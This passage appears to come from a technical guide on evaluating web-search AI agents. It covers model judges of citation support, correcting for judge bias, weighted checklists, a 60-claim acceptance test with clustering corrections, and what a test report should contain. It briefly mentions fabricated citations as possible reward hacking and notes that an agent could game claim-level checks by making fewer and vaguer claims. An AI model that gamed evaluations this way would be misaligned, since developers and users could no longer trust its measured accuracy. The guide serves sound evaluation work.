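| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.866 | 0.551 | 0.750 | 0.701 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.823 | 0.461 | 0.724 | 0.653 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.700 | 0.322 | 0.726 | 0.675 |
| Accepts everything | 0.885 | 0 | 0.311 | 0 |

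The imaginary judge, which never rejects a citation, gets a higher F1 for relevance than six of the eight real judges because 79.3% of the citations were relevant. Its kappa is 0, which means its agreement with the correct labels is no better than chance. A developer who looked only at F1 could pick a judge like this.

The real judges were usually too strict. All eight accepted 43% to 72% of the citations as relevant, a lower share than in the correct labels. They also rejected 18% to 47% of the claims that the pages supported, though they caught at least 86% of each kind of added error. Only 18.4% of the claims in this report were supported, so the wrong rejections had a limited effect on the total. They matter more in a good report. If pages support 80% of the claims and the judge rejects 47% of those, it will accept only about 42% of all claims, plus any unsupported ones it lets through.

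The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, but the differences in the judges' support scores were within the margin of error. The study used a single report full of planted errors, so its error rates may not apply to ordinary reports. It does show that a developer can try a cheap judge first.

### Testing the judge

The simplest way to test a judge is to compare its labels with people's labels on a sample of claims. The sample needs enough bad claims. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a system with a model judge agreed with 96% of 50 hand-checked labels on whether citations were real, but calling every citation real would have scored 88%. The difference was four citations, which could be chance (p = 0.125), though a further check showed that the judge was clearly better than calling everything real.

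Results for one judging task may not carry over to another. *GhostCite* (2026) tested whether 13 models with web search could sort valid references from invalid ones, using 100 references, half of them valid. The models averaged 38% accuracy, worse than guessing. The best, ERNIE, reached 56% by rejecting almost everything, including 44 of the 50 valid ones. By contrast, *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) found strong agreement (kappa 0.82) between a model judge and a legal expert on citations in Chinese legal reports. That judge had the source text and precise definitions of what to check, which probably made its task easier.

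Using several judges reduces only some errors. Wang and colleagues average the grades of two models, which should reduce the effect of either model's quirks. But *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that there are still no correct labels to check a panel against. The relevance results above support this, since all eight judges were too strict and their average would be too strict as well.

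With hand-labeled claims, a developer can estimate the judge's bias and correct for it:

true support rate = (judge's rate − false acceptances) / (1 − false acceptances − false rejections)

The false acceptance rate is the share of unsupported claims that the judge accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of supported claims that it rejects. If these are 10% and 15%, a reported support rate of 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.15) = 80% after correction. The labeled claims have to resemble those in the real test, because a judge that does well on claims about bus fares may do badly on legal arguments. Any uncertainty in the two error rates also makes the corrected rate uncertain.

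### Fixed checklists

Asking a judge for one overall grade works badly. When Wang and colleagues tried a single rating on a scale such as 0 to 10, even leading models agreed with people less than 60% of the time. Once a judge found a report generally good, it rarely checked it closely for errors.

Jeong had a similar problem, made worse because *OpenBioRQ*'s 12,553 questions have no known answers. When judges graded reports on general qualities, the correlation between their rankings was only 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation rose to 0.82 when they used a fixed checklist for each question.

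A strong model writes each checklist once, before any grading, with five to eight specific criteria. A criterion can name something the answer must mention, a gap in knowledge it must admit, a claim it must back with evidence, or a mistake it must avoid. One question asks whether treatments aimed at the brain's waste-clearance system can slow Alzheimer's disease. Its checklist requires the answer to admit that no such treatment has entered a trial for Alzheimer's. Each criterion has a weight *w* from 1 to 3, and the judge gives a verdict *v* of 1 (met), 0.5 (partly met) or 0 (not met). The score is the weighted average:

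score = Σwv / Σw

Here is how a checklist might grade one answer to the bus question:

| Criterion | Weight | What the answer does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives Brackwater's old and new fares | 3 | Gives both correctly | 1 |
| Gives Corvane's old and new fares | 3 | Gives the misprinted $2.20 | 0 |
| Gives Glenport's old and new fares | 3 | Reports a rise but omits the old fare | 0.5 |
| Avoids listing Dunmere as a 2026 rise | 2 | Leaves it out | 1 |
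| Links each fare to a page that states it | 2 | Has sound links for some fares | 0.5 |

The score is (3 + 0 + 1.5 + 2 + 1) / 13 ≈ 0.58. Jeong counts a question as solved at 0.5 or more, so this answer would pass even though one fare is wrong and another is missing. That threshold may suit open research questions, but a developer testing bus-fare searches should fail any answer that contains a wrong fare.

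Agreement between model judges rose from 0.35 to 0.82, but Jeong has not yet compared their grades with human experts' grades. A fixed checklist makes judges agree partly because it gives them all the same instructions, including any mistakes. If the checklist wrongly listed Corvane's new fare as $2.20, every judge would agree on the wrong grade. Someone who knows the subject should review the checklist before anyone uses it.

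Agreement on checklists also doesn't show whether citations are sound. More than 99% of the citations in Jeong's test led to real papers, but one judge estimated that 15.9% of those papers did not support the claim, while a judge from another model family estimated 10.6%. Without human labels, we can't tell which estimate is more accurate.

### An acceptance test with 60 claims

Before releasing an agent, a developer can have people check a random sample of its claims. Suppose they check 60 claims against reliable sources and find no errors. If the agent's true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

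p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

If a developer checks about 60 claims and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of claims gives nearly the same limit and is easier to remember. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 claims without an error.

One error among the 60 raises the limit to 7.7%, and two raise it to 10.1%. To allow one error and still show a rate below 5%, the developer needs a sample of 93 claims. The developer has to choose the sample size and the number of allowed errors in advance, because adding claims until the result looks good would invalidate the confidence level.

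Good agents often fail the test. An agent with a true error rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of producing 60 claims without an error (0.98⁶⁰), so failing doesn't prove that the rate is above 5%. Repeating the test after every small change also gives bad agents more chances to pass. An agent with a 5% error rate passes a single test about 4.6% of the time, but it has a 38% chance of passing at least one of ten.

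The calculation assumes that the claims are independent, which is unlikely when many come from the same report. If an agent misreads one fare table, several sentences in that report may be wrong. With *m* claims from each report, a sample of *n* claims is worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent claims, where ρ is the correlation between errors in the same report. The table assumes that ρ is 0.2 and that nobody finds an error:

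| Source of the 60 claims | Equivalent independent claims | Highest likely error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 reports, one claim each | 60 | 4.9% |
| 20 reports, three claims each | 43 | 6.8% |
| 6 reports, ten claims each | 21 | 13% |
| 3 reports, twenty claims each | 12.5 | 21% |

A developer can't estimate how errors cluster from a sample with no errors, so they have to take ρ from earlier tests or avoid the problem by drawing one claim from each of 60 reports. The questions behind those reports should also resemble what users will ask, because a developer would learn little about the agent's accuracy on medical questions from 60 reports on bus fares.

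A program should list all the claims in each report and randomly pick which ones to check, because people tend to choose claims that are easy to check. Checkers also make mistakes, and if they miss one error in five, the limit rises from 4.9% to 6.1%.

This test checks only what the agent wrote. A report that leaves out Glenport could pass if all its claims are correct, and an agent could score better by making fewer and vaguer claims. The developer also needs questions with complete answer keys, such as the bus question, to measure what is missing.

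### What to report

No single number describes a web-search agent well enough for someone to choose one. A useful test report would include:

| Measure | What to give |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The share of questions answered correctly, with a confidence range |
| Support | The share of claims that their cited pages support, with unreadable pages counted separately |
| Steadiness | The chance that two runs give conflicting answers, and the number of runs |
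| Refusals | How often the agent declines answerable questions, and how often it declines unanswerable ones |
| Cost | The average per question, including all agents, failed runs and search fees |
| Time | The median wait and the wait for the slowest 5% of questions |

An agent that declines some questions can be more useful than one with higher accuracy. Suppose one agent gets 80 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, while another gets 75 right, 5 wrong and declines 20. The first has higher accuracy, but the second is more useful if a wrong answer does more than a third as much harm as a right answer does good, because it gives 5 fewer right answers and 15 fewer wrong ones.

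The report should also give the model versions, the search provider, the judge and its instructions, the blocked sites and the date of the test. Without these details, another tester can't tell whether a different score comes from a better agent or a different set-up.

Comparisons between single and parallel agents need equal budgets. Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5 on BrowseComp comes fairly close to this. The single agent could use 10 million tokens, and each member of a ten-agent team could use 1 million. The team scored 93.6%, 3.1 points above the best single agent, and was 5.9 times as fast as the single agent with the 10-million-token limit. A five-agent team was 5.6 times as fast, so doubling the team saved little more time. Despite the equal token limits, cost rose with the number of agents.

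The times are also calculated. Anthropic divided each agent's tokens by a fixed processing speed, added the time its tools took, and used the slowest agent's total. This makes comparisons fairer by excluding delays from busy servers, but users still experience those delays. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic refined the calculation to account for agents waiting on one another. The earlier calculation may have missed some of that waiting, in which case 5.9 is somewhat too high.

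If a team of agents costs four times as much as a single-agent run, the same money could pay for one longer single-agent run or for four runs with an aggregator. Plotting accuracy against cost, and separately against time, shows which system is most accurate for a given budget or deadline.
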